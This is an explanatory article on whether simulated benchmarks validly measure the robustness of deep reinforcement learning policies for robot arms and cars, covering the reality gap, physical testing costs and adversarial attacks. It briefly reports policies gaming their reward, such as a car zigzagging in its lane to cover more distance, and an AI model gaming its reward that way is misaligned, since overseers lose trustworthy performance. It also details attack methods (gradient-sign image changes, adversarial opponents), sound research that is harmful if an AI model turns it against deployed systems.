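# Validity of simulated benchmarks for robustness research on deep reinforcement learning policies

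## What would make a simulated robustness test valid?

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error, giving each attempt at a task a numerical reward and adjusting the network so that later attempts earn more. The trained network is called a policy, and it turns what a robot or vehicle observes into its next action. Robustness is how well a policy keeps working when its observations, its actions, the physics or the other agents around it differ from those in training. Researchers usually measure it on simulated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks with a score, because physical cars and robot arms are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous to test. But a simulator only approximates the physical machine, and researchers disagree about how much a failure in simulation shows about what would happen outside the simulator.

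### One step of control

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained deep RL policies in simulation for assembly tasks such as pushing a peg into a hole, then ran the same networks on a physical Franka arm, a seven-joint research robot. At each step, the peg-insertion policy receives 28 numbers: the seven joint angles, the pose (position and orientation) of the fingertips, the pose of the target, and the target's pose relative to the fingertips. The last two contain deliberate errors. The network, which keeps some memory of earlier steps, turns these numbers into an action, which is a small shift and rotation of the gripper.

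A conventional controller turns that action into motor commands. It behaves like a spring between the gripper and the commanded pose, computing joint torques 1,000 times a second until the next action arrives a sixtieth of a second later. The arm moves, the peg slides in or catches on the rim, and the sensors supply the next 28 numbers. Later deep RL systems use the same loop, but *InsertAnything* (2026) adds fingertip force to the observations, and the policy in *USER* (2026) sends only ten targets a second to a controller running at 1,000 Hz.

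Tang and colleagues' policy needs a reward only while it trains in simulation, not when it runs on the physical arm. At each step, the simulator gives a larger reward the closer the peg's surface is to its fully inserted position, and it adds a bonus for success. A team that trains on hardware needs a way to measure success there, and *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026) uses an image classifier tuned on 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples.

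A simulated test keeps the same network but calculates everything that happens between the action and the next observation. Tang and colleagues' simulator updates its physics 120 times a second, so two updates represent everything the arm, the peg and the hole do during one step. Contact is the hard part to simulate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulators commonly reduce contact to points with simplified friction, treat the robot's links as perfectly stiff and let motors respond at once. Real motors lag, gears have play, and the vendor's firmware filters commands in ways the robot's owner often cannot inspect. Simulated sensor noise tends to follow a simple bell curve, while real noise depends on distance, surface, motion and temperature. Messages between real components also arrive late or get lost. A team can cover some of these differences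 by varying them at random in training. *Play2Perfect* (2026), for example, trained assembly policies with random action delays, delayed joint readings and errors in object positions.

A driving simulator needs all of that plus a road, weather and traffic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a driving test into six parts: the scenario, the other actors, perception, localization (working out where the car is), actuation, and the computer with its driving software. Each part can be real or simulated, so a test in which a physical car brakes for a virtual pedestrian is partly simulated.

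The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated run and in the corresponding physical run. Aljalbout and colleagues separate it from the performance gap, which they define for a policy π as

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

where J is the total reward the policy can expect. A policy that tolerates the differences can have a small performance gap in spite of a large reality gap, so nobody needs a perfect simulator. Trouble also comes from the other direction, because a small physical error matters a great deal if training settles on behaviour that pays only because of it. Simulated parts can sink slightly into one another, for example. Tang and colleagues discarded every training attempt in which peg and socket overlapped by more than a millimetre, and gave less weight to attempts with smaller overlaps, to keep the policy from learning to insert pegs through solid metal.

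### Four places where things go wrong

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks in which small modules sit between the policy and the simulator and alter what passes. The simulator holds a state s, but the policy acts on an altered version D(s). The policy outputs an action a, but the simulator carries out an altered one. A third kind of module changes the simulated world itself. Taking other agents out of that last group gives four sources of trouble:

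- Altered observations. Rain smears a car's camera image. An arm's estimate of where the hole is comes out a millimetre off.
- Altered actions. A steering command takes effect a tenth of a second late. A weak motor moves the gripper less far than the policy asked.
- Altered physics. A wet road gives the tyres less grip. The peg is heavier or more slippery than any peg in training.
- Other agents. A driver cuts in. A person, or a second robot arm, reaches into the workspace.

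Gu and colleagues count other agents as part of the environment, and one of their tasks has a second arm that obstructs the first. Other agents should have a separate entry because, unlike a wet road, they can react to the policy.

Any of the four can happen by chance or by design, and disturbances under the same limit can have very different effects in the two cases. Suppose the error in the hole's position is redrawn at random sixty times a second, anywhere between −1 and +1 mm. The average error over one second is usually within a tenth of a millimetre of zero, so a policy with memory could in principle work out where the hole is. An adversary under the same limit can hold the error at +1 mm throughout. The holes in Tang and colleagues' experiments leave 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance, so the peg would land on the rim and the policy would have to search for the opening. A cleverer adversary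 would wait until the search came close and then switch the sign of the error.

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, give the standard form of an attack on observations. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ that

maximizes L( f(x), f(x′) ) subject to ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

where f is the network, L measures how far its output has moved, and ε caps the size of the alteration. An attacker who can read the network's weights can calculate a good x′ directly. One who cannot may train a learned adversary, a second policy whose reward rises when the first one fails. The threat model is the statement of what the adversary can see, change and know, and an attack result means little without it. Random testing estimates how often a policy fails under some distribution of disturbances. An attack looks for the worst case within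 a limit, and a policy that fails under every attack may still fail rarely in ordinary use.

### Validity belongs to a claim

A simulator's validity depends on the claim it is used to test, so the same simulator can provide good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Höfer, Bekris and colleagues (2021), in *Sim2Real in Robotics and Automation*, accept that an imprecise simulator may be good enough for some tasks and fail for others. After mapping 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues reach a similar position for driving, that the real-world content in an experiment has to be judged against the claim under evaluation. For robustness research, it helps to separate three increasingly demanding claims.

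An existence claim is a claim that a kind of weakness can occur in some class of policies, so one good example is enough to support it. A simulated policy can serve as the example for a claim about networks trained with deep RL, and the simulator need not resemble any machine. For a claim about policies running on physical arms, the disturbance must also be one that a physical adversary or accident could produce, and the failure must come from the policy rather than from a fault in the simulator, such as a peg that jams because two simulated surfaces overlap.

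A ranking claim holds that one policy, or one training method, is more robust than another. A simulator can badly misjudge absolute performance and still support such a claim, provided its error is similar for everything being compared. If it lowers every policy's success rate by fifteen percentage points, the ranking stays the same. Errors that affect some candidates more than others are more dangerous because they can change the ranking. In a peg-insertion task, for example, one policy might find the hole by pressing the peg along the rim, while another lines the peg up in the air first. A simulator with poor contact physics will misjudge the first policy much more than the second.

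A simulated test can compare finished policies or training methods, and the two need different physical checks. To compare finished policies, the researcher runs two fixed networks in the simulator, and a physical check would run the same two networks on a robot. To compare methods, the researcher trains new policies with each one, several times because training is partly random, and hopes that the better method will also be better on other problems. A physical check would then mean using both methods to produce policies for a physical machine, which costs far more. The ranking of the methods may also change between two nearly identical simulated tasks, as Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) found in *Can we hop in general?* with two versions of a one-legged hopping robot.

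A rate claim is a claim that a policy fails in a given share of real runs. To support one, a simulated test must get the level of performance right as well as the ranking, and it must include scenarios in their real-world proportions. Even a carefully built simulator can get the level wrong. With errors of up to 2 mm in the target position, Tang and colleagues' peg-insertion policy succeeded in 86.8% of 5,000 simulated trials. On the physical arm, with the same range of errors, it fully inserted the peg in 46 of 60 trials, or 76.7%. With only 60 trials, the 95% interval is roughly 65% to 86%, so the true difference could be slight or large. The team traced nearly all the physical failures to the part slipping in the gripper or wedging in its socket, both of which depend on friction and contact. Physical testing is impractical for rare failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing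 a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road.

### False confidence and false alarms

A simulated test can miss a failure that occurs in reality (false confidence) or show one that does not (a false alarm). *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), the report of a research workshop, attributes both errors at least partly to the reality gap and calls field testing "still the gold standard for robotics".

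The numbers in the following table are invented. An engineer runs one policy through 100 scenarios, first in a simulator and then on a physical arm.

| | Physical arm fails | Physical arm succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm fails | 14 | 6 (false alarms) |
| Simulated arm succeeds | 6 (false confidence) | 74 |

The simulated and physical arms each fail in 20 of 100 scenarios. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the performance gap is zero, even though the simulated result is wrong in 12 scenarios, with six false alarms and six cases of false confidence. In any such table, simulated failures minus physical failures equals false alarms minus cases of false confidence, so matching totals show only that the two kinds of error cancel. That may be enough to support a claim about the failure rate, if the errors can be relied on to cancel in the next test. But an engineer who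 used the simulator to decide which scenarios to fix would waste effort on six and miss six others.

Suppose two other arms each have their own simulator (the numbers are still invented). Each simulator again shows 20 failures in 100 scenarios, and again gives the wrong result in 12 scenarios. The first arm really fails in 32 scenarios, the 20 its simulator showed and 12 it missed. The second arm really fails in only 8, and its simulator's other 12 failures are artefacts. The two arms look equally robust in simulation, but the first really fails four times as often as the second.

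Which error does more harm depends on the claim. If a claim that physical arms can fail in some way rests on a single example, one false alarm can leave it unsupported, while missed failures elsewhere would not affect it. A claim that testing found no serious weakness is instead vulnerable to missed failures. The table also assumes that each scenario has one fixed outcome, but a physical arm given the same scenario twice may fail once and succeed once. A comparison therefore needs repeated runs in each cell, and some simulators vary from run to run as well.

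### Product simulators and benchmarks

Voelcker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of simulation tool that much of the argument over simulation conflates. An engineer with a particular robot may build a simulator of it, measure where the two differ, and use the simulator to train the robot's controller. Tang and colleagues did this with their own arm and parts, and they removed friction and damping terms that developers often add to keep a simulation stable without checking them against the hardware. The engineer validates such a simulator by comparing it with the one robot it models.

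A benchmark represents a class of problems. Researchers use it to test whether a training method works well, and few of them care about the resulting policy. Voelcker and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a method that does well on the benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar objectives. Resemblance to one particular car or arm is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. The objection that a benchmark looks nothing like a real vehicle therefore applies when someone quotes a benchmark score as a real failure rate, but not when the claim is about training methods. In 2021, Höfer and colleagues warned of "Sim2Null" research, simulation-only work that does not generalize to the real world. They still argued against discarding simulation-only work by default, because standardized tasks allow repeatable comparisons.

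### Policies trained by imitation

Much of the newest evidence comparing simulated and physical results comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs) rather than deep reinforcement learning policies. VLAs are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions, and many current manipulation policies are of this type. Developers usually train them by imitation, without a reward, adjusting the network until it reproduces the actions in recorded demonstrations.

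Evidence about VLAs applies only partly to deep RL. Both kinds of policy drive the same arms through the same sort of controller, so incorrect friction in a simulator affects tests of both. But a deep RL policy trained in a simulator has had many attempts to settle on behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors. A test in the same simulator will not reveal this, so it tends to give false confidence. A VLA trained on recordings of physical robots has had no such opportunity, but rendered images may be unfamiliar to it, and it may fail in simulation at tasks it can do in a real kitchen. Its simulated scores are therefore more likely to be too low. Close agreement between simulated and physical scores for VLAs is encouraging evidence about the simulator's physics, but rather weak evidence that simulated scores can be trusted for policies trained in that simulator. The two groups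 also increasingly overlap. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats reinforcement learning as one of the stages that can follow a VLA's initial training, and a VLA that goes through such a stage in a simulator can also come to depend on the simulator's errors.

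## Why is it costly to build a driving or manipulation policy and connect a test to it?

The surest way to find out whether a policy depends on a simulator's errors is to run it on the physical machine. To do that, researchers need a policy, a machine, a working connection between the two, and a way to tell when the policy has failed. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulation, including scarce data, delays, safety limits and incompletely specified rewards. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) restates them, and *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2021) notes that simulation-only research often ignores some of them. Reports from 2026 still describe most of them.

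### Obtaining a policy

Training a policy directly on the machine means taking every step in real time, and methods that work in simulation can take a great many steps. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated fighters that had already trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps. At an assumed 20 steps a second, one physical robot would need

680,000,000 / 20 = 34,000,000 seconds ≈ 394 days

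1,360,000,000 / 20 = 68,000,000 seconds ≈ 787 days

of uninterrupted practice. Real practice has interruptions. When Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, trained a deep RL policy on a UR5, a six-joint industrial arm, 100 minutes of experience took about three hours, including the time to return the arm to its starting position. At that ratio, the fighters' training would last between just under two years and nearly four.

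The calculation mainly shows that some simulated training is far beyond what hardware could support. Teams that train on physical robots choose smaller tasks or algorithms that need less data. The UR5, for example, learned to reach for a point in 150,000 steps. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a small four-legged robot for deep RL research, with experiments that should give positive results within an hour.

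Harder tasks still take a lot of practice. *QT-Opt* (2018) trained a deep RL policy on 580,000 real grasps, which seven robots collected with little human help.

A team can also train in simulation and move the finished policy to the robot, as Tang and colleagues did with their peg-insertion policy. The team then needs a good simulator instead of months of robot time. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that simulation may be impractical for an arm that has to assemble arbitrary objects, because someone would have to model every object. The team also still needs a robot to check the result.

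### Hardware, sensors and calibration

OpenAI used deep RL to make a robotic hand turn objects between its fingers. According to Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, the project had a team of 16 people and used 16 tracking cameras, three colour cameras and 26 magnetic sensors around the hand. To repeat or extend the work, other groups need an equivalent installation or access to the original.

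Cameras also need calibration. A camera gives the hole's position relative to the camera, but the arm's movements are controlled relative to its base, so someone has to measure how the camera is placed relative to that base. If a technician then knocks the camera mount by a millimetre, every later estimate is wrong by about a millimetre, which is more than the clearance around the pegs in Tang and colleagues' experiments. In a robustness test, such an error adds an unintended disturbance that can look just like a weakness in the policy.

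A second copy of the same robot may not behave like the first. *ROBEL* (2019), which introduced a family of low-cost robots for reinforcement learning, reports that a policy trained on one copy reproduced the desired behaviour on another. Zhou and colleagues are less confident that policies will transfer between copies of their own camera-based equipment, and recommend that each laboratory train its agents afresh on the copy it builds. This repeats the experiment with a new policy, so it can test the training method but not the original policy.

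### Real-time control and delay

An ordinary simulator pauses while the network computes its next action, but a physical arm keeps moving, so the policy always acts on slightly old information. Mahmood and colleagues measured how much this delay affects learning on a task in which the UR5 arm had to move its fingertip to random points using two of its joints. The arm's controller sent joint readings every 8 milliseconds, and the policy chose a new action every 40 milliseconds. For each variation of the set-up, the team trained five policies, starting from the same five initial networks and using the same sequences of targets each time.

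Over a cable, readings arrived between 7.8 and 8.6 milliseconds apart. Over Wi-Fi, the interval ranged from 0.2 to 127 milliseconds, and the policies learned much less well. The team then went back to the cable and added random delays. Delaying action updates by an average of 80 milliseconds seriously impaired learning. Delaying commands to the arm by an average of only 2 milliseconds prevented the policies from learning at all. The controller was meant to receive a command every 8 milliseconds, so irregular commands may have disrupted the arm's operation as well as the policy's learning.

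The time between decisions mattered too. Policies that chose a new action every 8 milliseconds did worse than the baseline, perhaps because so little changes in that time that an action's effect is hard to see. An interval of 80 milliseconds improved on the baseline, and 160 was much worse. These results all concern training, and a finished policy might tolerate delays that would have stopped it from learning. But a benchmark that omits timing cannot reveal this kind of problem.

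The same experiments are also good evidence that physical tests can be repeatable. The team ran its baseline four times, on different days and on different UR5 arms, and runs with the same random seed produced very similar learning curves. But *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), an outside attempt to repeat a related UR5 study by Mahmood's group, left out two of the study's four algorithms because the necessary code changes were not public.

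### Resetting the scene

A simulator can restore the same starting scene at any time with almost no effort. With a physical robot, somebody usually has to put things back. In the experiments of *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a person closed the drawer after each attempt that left it open, and moved objects to a planned sequence of starting positions as training went on. Some resets are harder than others, and *Leave no Trace* (2017) illustrates this by comparing pushing a block out of reach with breaking a wine glass. It proposed training a second policy to undo what the first one did.

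Robots can do part of this work themselves. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) cites a project that trained a robotic hand for over 60 hours without human resets by choosing tasks that reset one another. But people still have to watch for problems. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a "human bottleneck", in which fatigue and the cost of supervision limit how long a robot can train. People can intervene less as the policy improves. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), they intervened in roughly 15–20% of steps early in training and in 0–3% near the end.

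Robustness tests make resets even harder by deliberately pushing the policy into states it cannot recover from. Self-resetting robots also make a fair comparison difficult, because a weak policy that has to restore the scene will leave itself harder starting positions than a strong one.

### Measuring reward or failure

On a physical robot, researchers have to measure whatever the reward depends on. Mahmood and colleagues chose a task that needed only the joint sensors for this, because the reward was the distance between the fingertip and the target. *The Open Ant* uses an overhead webcam that tracks printed markers on the robot.

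Manipulation tasks are less convenient to score. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that had learned by imitation to pick up objects and to open and close doors and drawers. The robot tried again when GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, classified an attempt as a failure. Retrying raised the success rate for picking up objects to about 90%, and most of the remaining failures occurred because GPT-4o had classified a failed attempt as a success. A test that used the same classifications for scoring would have counted those failures as successes.

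A robustness test may need to record harm as well as failure at the task. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked VLAs against explicit safety rules in simulated household tasks and found that 6–21% of successful runs broke a rule, for example by spilling something or knocking it over. The simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can check each rule at every step. In a real kitchen, checking each extra rule requires a sensor or an observer.

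### Wear and safety

*ROBEL* warns that aggressive exploration can wear out a robot or permanently damage it through collisions, and *Practice Is Not Free* proposes counting the robot time, wear and human attention that each practice attempt uses. Wear can also bias a test. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a policy usually gets no direct measurement of how worn the robot's motors and joints are, so a worn robot seems to obey different physics. If a team tests one policy on Monday and another on Friday, part of the difference in results may come from gearbox wear. Alternating between the policies reduces the problem but requires more changeovers.

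Teams protect their robots by limiting what the policy can do. When Mahmood and colleagues let an untrained policy command joint positions, the arm made violent movements that triggered emergency stops. They switched to commanding joint speeds, capped at 0.3 radians a second, and kept the fingertip inside a box. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar boundary, which ends the attempt with zero reward if crossed, and a forbidden region beneath a metal hook that the arm kept hitting.

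These limits are sensible, but they make the physical test an approximation too. A policy that looks robust at low speed inside a safety box may be fragile at the speed a factory would require. An adversary confined to the box may never reach the failures that matter most. Public roads have no such box, and Lambertenghi and colleagues observe that a road test exposes other road users to the failures it is meant to find.

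### One game in three settings

Most of these costs disappear if the task is a video game, because nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt. Zhou and colleagues used a video game to measure how much difficulty comes from cameras and real-time operation alone. In July 2026, they reported training three agents to play the Atari game Breakout. Each trained for 10 million steps with DQN, a standard deep RL algorithm that learns to estimate the future score from each action. Outside this study, such an agent would usually be called a policy.

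The first agent trained in an ordinary simulation, where it received images directly from the game and the game waited for each action. The second received images from a camera pointed at the screen, but the game still waited. The third ran on a separate computer, also used a camera, and pressed keys through an emulated keyboard, while the game ran at 60 frames a second whether or not the agent had acted. A cable between the two computers carried the reward. Apart from the computers, the equipment cost less than $400.

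The team converted game scores to a human-normalised score,

(agent's score − random player's score) / (average human's score − random player's score)

so 0 means random play and 1 means average human play. The scores below average the middle half of 100 test games.

| | Simulation | Camera input | Full physical loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 0.3 days | 8.2 days | 19.1 days |
| Agent trained in this setting | 11.6 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
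| Agent trained in simulation | 11.6 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Agent trained in this setting, image shifted by five pixels | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The training times correspond to nearly 400 steps a second in simulation, about 14 with the camera and about 6 in the full loop. The full loop therefore took more than sixty times as long as simulation, even without a robot, resets or wear. The agent trained in simulation played far better than a person in simulation but almost at random in the other two setups, although the camera images were only slightly blurred, dim and distorted. Training on camera images didn't produce a generally robust agent either, as the scores of the two agents trained on them collapsed when the cropped area of the image was moved up by five pixels.

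The abstract reports a loss of 1160%, measured as a percentage of the gap between random and human play. In units of that gap, the agent's score fell from 11.6 to nearly zero, a loss of a little over 99% of the original score.

The comparison covers one game, one algorithm and one trained agent in each setting. Repeated test games show how consistently an agent plays but not how much a second training run would differ, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.49 could be partly due to chance. The full loop also differs from the camera-only version in several ways at once. For instance, each key press lasted 116 milliseconds to match human typing, which limited how often the agent could act.

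The team also did not prepare the simulation-trained agent by varying the images during its training. The experiment is good evidence that an unprepared agent can fail completely after small changes to its input. But it doesn't measure how large the gap would be for a robot arm or a car, or for a policy whose developers had prepared it for the transfer.

### How many physical runs does a test need?

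Suppose an arm completes 300 runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

and the team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails in at most about 1% of runs. At three minutes a run, including the reset, this takes 15 hours. That is affordable, but the result covers only one policy under one set of conditions, and only if the runs are independent. Five kinds of disturbance at three strengths each would need 225 hours. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% instead of 1% takes ten times as many runs.

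Comparing two good policies takes even longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a policy that fails in 1% of runs and one that fails in 2%, a team would need about 2,300 runs of each, or roughly 230 hours in total. Peng and colleagues tested their VLAs in more than 23,000 simulated runs. At three minutes each, that many runs on one physical arm would take 48 days around the clock.

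Attacks also require training. Each learned adversary in Gleave and colleagues' study trained for 20 million steps, which would take more than 11 days at 20 steps a second. For most of that time, the tested robot would be losing fights to an adversary that was still training.

Fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate through road tests is impractical. If human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, to take a round figure, then by the same reasoning as for the arm, a company would need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe. At an average of 50 km/h, this would take a single car almost 700 years and a fleet of 100 cars almost seven. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, a change to the software can also require new evidence, so the company might have to start again before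 finishing.

Robotics researcher Eric Jang changed his mind about simulation because of the number of runs involved. In 2021 he described a three-year project in which his team had mostly avoided simulators. He had thought this was the better way to work because real rooms are messy without anyone having to program the mess, and a team can buy a complicated toy that might take weeks to model. A team also can't know whether a simulator is accurate until it has run the real robot.

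The difficulty appeared once the project succeeded, because a robot that can attempt hundreds of tasks needs testing across many tasks, objects, rooms and lighting conditions. If it succeeds about half the time, a team needs around 5,000 runs to know its success rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and it needs that precision because most later improvements are small. At three minutes a run, that is 250 hours for each new version. Testing on a few tasks takes less time but can miss drops in performance on the others. Jang concluded that researchers working on general-purpose robots now needed simulation or some other way to evaluate a policy off the robot.

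Jang's argument doesn't depend on how the policy learned, so it applies to both deep RL and imitation learning. It is a strong argument that physical testing alone will be too slow, but it doesn't show that simulated results are correct, and Jang still regarded the reality gap as a problem. Thousands of runs in a biased simulator give a precise but inaccurate estimate of physical performance, as may have happened in Tang and colleagues' peg-insertion trials. Jang suggested combining simulation with other indirect measures and checking how well they predict physical results.

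### Connecting a policy to somebody else's test

A good policy may still not run on a good test, because it requires particular observations in a particular order and produces actions in a format that only some controllers accept. For example, Tang and colleagues' peg-insertion network takes seven joint angles among its 28 inputs, but a UR5 arm has only six joints. Even if the input layer were changed, the network would need retraining because it learned how a different arm moves.

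Action formats cause similar problems. In the simulated reaching task that Mahmood and colleagues imitated, the policy sets the torque at each joint. The UR5 accepts only positions or speeds, so the team had to design a different task. The two formats it accepts also behave differently. The controller filters commands before it moves the arm, and policies that commanded smoothed positions learned much less well than policies that commanded speeds. A test that limits an adversary to "10% of the action range" would therefore allow different physical disturbances on different robots.

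Camera position is also part of the interface, as the five-pixel failure in Breakout suggests. Cui and colleagues avoided much of this problem by moving the interface to the robot's hand. They recorded demonstrations with a handheld gripper that carried an iPhone, then put a motorized version of the same gripper and phone on each robot. Their policy outputs the gripper's motion instead of joint commands, so a conventional controller can compute each arm's joint movements.

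The team then ran the same trained network on four different robots, adapting only the gripper mount and that controller. Success at picking up objects ranged from 70% to 83%, and the arm with the shortest forward reach scored lowest. Cui and colleagues say that such tests measure system integration as much as the policy. The team's approach is a convincing solution for grippers and imitation-trained policies, but only because the team controlled the hardware at both ends.

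A robustness test must also be able to alter an observation before it reaches the policy, or an action before it reaches the controller. The program that does this takes time to run. A simulator can pause while it runs, but on a robot the added delay is itself a disturbance. The tester therefore needs a control run in which the program is present but changes nothing.

Company driving software is harder to connect to, because outsiders usually get a complete car without access to its internal signals. They can put an obstacle or a strange sign in front of the car and watch how it responds, but they usually can't alter individual camera images, read the planned steering command or return the software to a chosen state. They also may not know whether an update has changed the policy between two runs. Most attacks on observations and actions need at least some of that access. It is also hard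 to tell whether a closed system failed because of the learned policy or a conventional component around it.

### Deep RL policies on real cars

A prominent example of deep RL on a full-size car comes from Wayve, a British self-driving company. Its co-founder Alex Kendall claims in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Alumni stories* that Wayve was the first to show that a reinforcement learning system could learn to drive a real vehicle from camera images. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the system learned in a day, with occasional corrections from a safety driver.

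In the 2018 demonstration, the car learned only to follow a lane, using 11 episodes of training data. Success was hard to measure here too. When Wayve's engineers rewarded a car for the distance it covered without the safety driver stepping in, it learned to zigzag within its lane, because a winding path is longer. To drive on public roads, the company turned to demonstrations by human drivers. Wayve's later systems therefore differ from the 2018 policy in more than size, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

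Outsiders apparently cannot obtain the network that drove the car in 2018. Even with the network, they would need a vehicle with the same camera position and a matching connection to its steering and speed control. To test a deep RL driving policy, a researcher outside such a company will usually have to train one, either in a simulator or on a small model car such as DonkeyCar or F1TENTH. These cars have real sensors and motors, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that a result on a small car does not by itself carry over to a full-size one.

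## What do robustness researchers test on instead?

Researchers who have no car or robot arm, and no policy to run on one, can test in simulation instead. The common options, from simplest to most complex, are Atari games, simulated walking bodies, simulated robot arms, small traffic simulators and CARLA, a detailed simulator of city driving. All of them can avoid the resets, scoring problems and delays of physical tests, but they differ in what the policy observes, what it controls and how much computing a run takes.

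### Atari games

For Atari games, the usual software converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels and gives the policy network the last four images, a total of 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. The network picks one of at most 18 joystick moves, which the game repeats for four frames.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used this arrangement in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, which they describe as the first study of adversarial inputs to already trained deep RL policies. They trained policies on four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms: DQN, which was also used in the Breakout experiment, and TRPO and A3C, which adjust the probability of each action directly. For each of the twelve combinations of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, then attacked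 up to three of the best.

Training a TRPO or A3C policy took 200 million steps, which required 1.5 to 2 days on a rented server at roughly 1,200 to 1,500 steps a second. Training all sixty policies one at a time on such a server would have taken 100 to 120 days. That is a real expense, but a university group can rent many machines at once.

The attacker in this study changes the image after the game has produced it and before the network reads it. An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate the change with the fast gradient sign method:

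η = ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

Here x is the image, θ the weights and y the policy's output, while J increases as the policy favors its originally preferred action less. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise J, and the attack changes every pixel by ε in that direction. Huang and colleagues chose this method because it is fast to compute, accepting that a slower one might succeed more often.

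With ε = 0.001, the attack cut the score by half or more in many cases. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 is a quarter of one level and disappears when the image is stored. An attacker can therefore use it only by writing directly to the network's input, not by placing an object in front of a camera.

The team also let the attacker concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. That total is 0.001 × 28,224 ≈ 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white, and concentrating it did more damage for the same ε. In Pong, one such change drew a fake ball, visible to a person, below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

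Attackers without the target's weights trained their own policy on the same game, calculated the changes for that policy and applied them to the target. This was less effective, and even less so if the attacker had used a different training algorithm, but it still lowered scores significantly in most games. DQN policies were generally the most vulnerable.

Each reported score averages ten games. Huang and colleagues compared several kinds of attack and several levels of attacker knowledge, but they did not test random changes of the same size. Random changes as small as 0.001 would probably do very little. At larger values of ε, though, the results do not show how much of the damage came from the attacker's choice of pixels and how much any change of that size would have caused.

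The team suggested that someone might paint a road to confuse a car's lane-following policy. They based this on other researchers' work with image classifiers and did not test it. Their own attack calculated a new change for every image, whereas paint stays the same as the car approaches, so the road example is a conjecture. The Atari results are good evidence that some image-based deep RL policies are vulnerable to an attacker who can modify their input directly.

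### Walking bodies in MuJoCo

MuJoCo is a physics engine, a program that calculates how jointed bodies move and touch things. Researchers use it to simulate a few standard bodies, including Hopper (one leg), HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged runner), Ant (four legs) and Humanoid. The policy normally receives joint positions and speeds instead of images, and it sets the torque at each joint. Hopper's policy receives 11 numbers and outputs three, so its network can be very small.

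Gleave and colleagues used two such bodies at a time because they wanted an attacker with more plausible powers. Gleave (2020) explained in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that an attacker can rarely change a policy's input directly. Another driver, for example, can affect what a car's camera records, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. The team therefore let the attacker control only an opponent's body.

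The games were a penalty shootout, a race in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a line, and sumo wrestling between humanoids or between ants. Each policy observed the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The attacker could play unlimited games against the tested policy, called the victim, but could not read its weights. The victim never changed during the attack, so it could be treated as part of the simulated world:

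T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(· | s)

T gives the next state from the current state s and both players' actions. The victim's policy π_v supplies its action a_v, so an ordinary deep RL algorithm only has to learn to choose the adversary's action a_α. The team rewarded the adversary for winning and penalized it for losing or drawing. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores. These figures exclude a search through 100 combinations of training settings. The team trained five adversaries for each victim, kept the best and measured its win rate over 1,000 games.

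In the race, the adversary won by lying on the ground in contorted positions. The runner fell over even though the adversary never stood up or touched it. To find out why, the team "masked" the runner by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the ordinary runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
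| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

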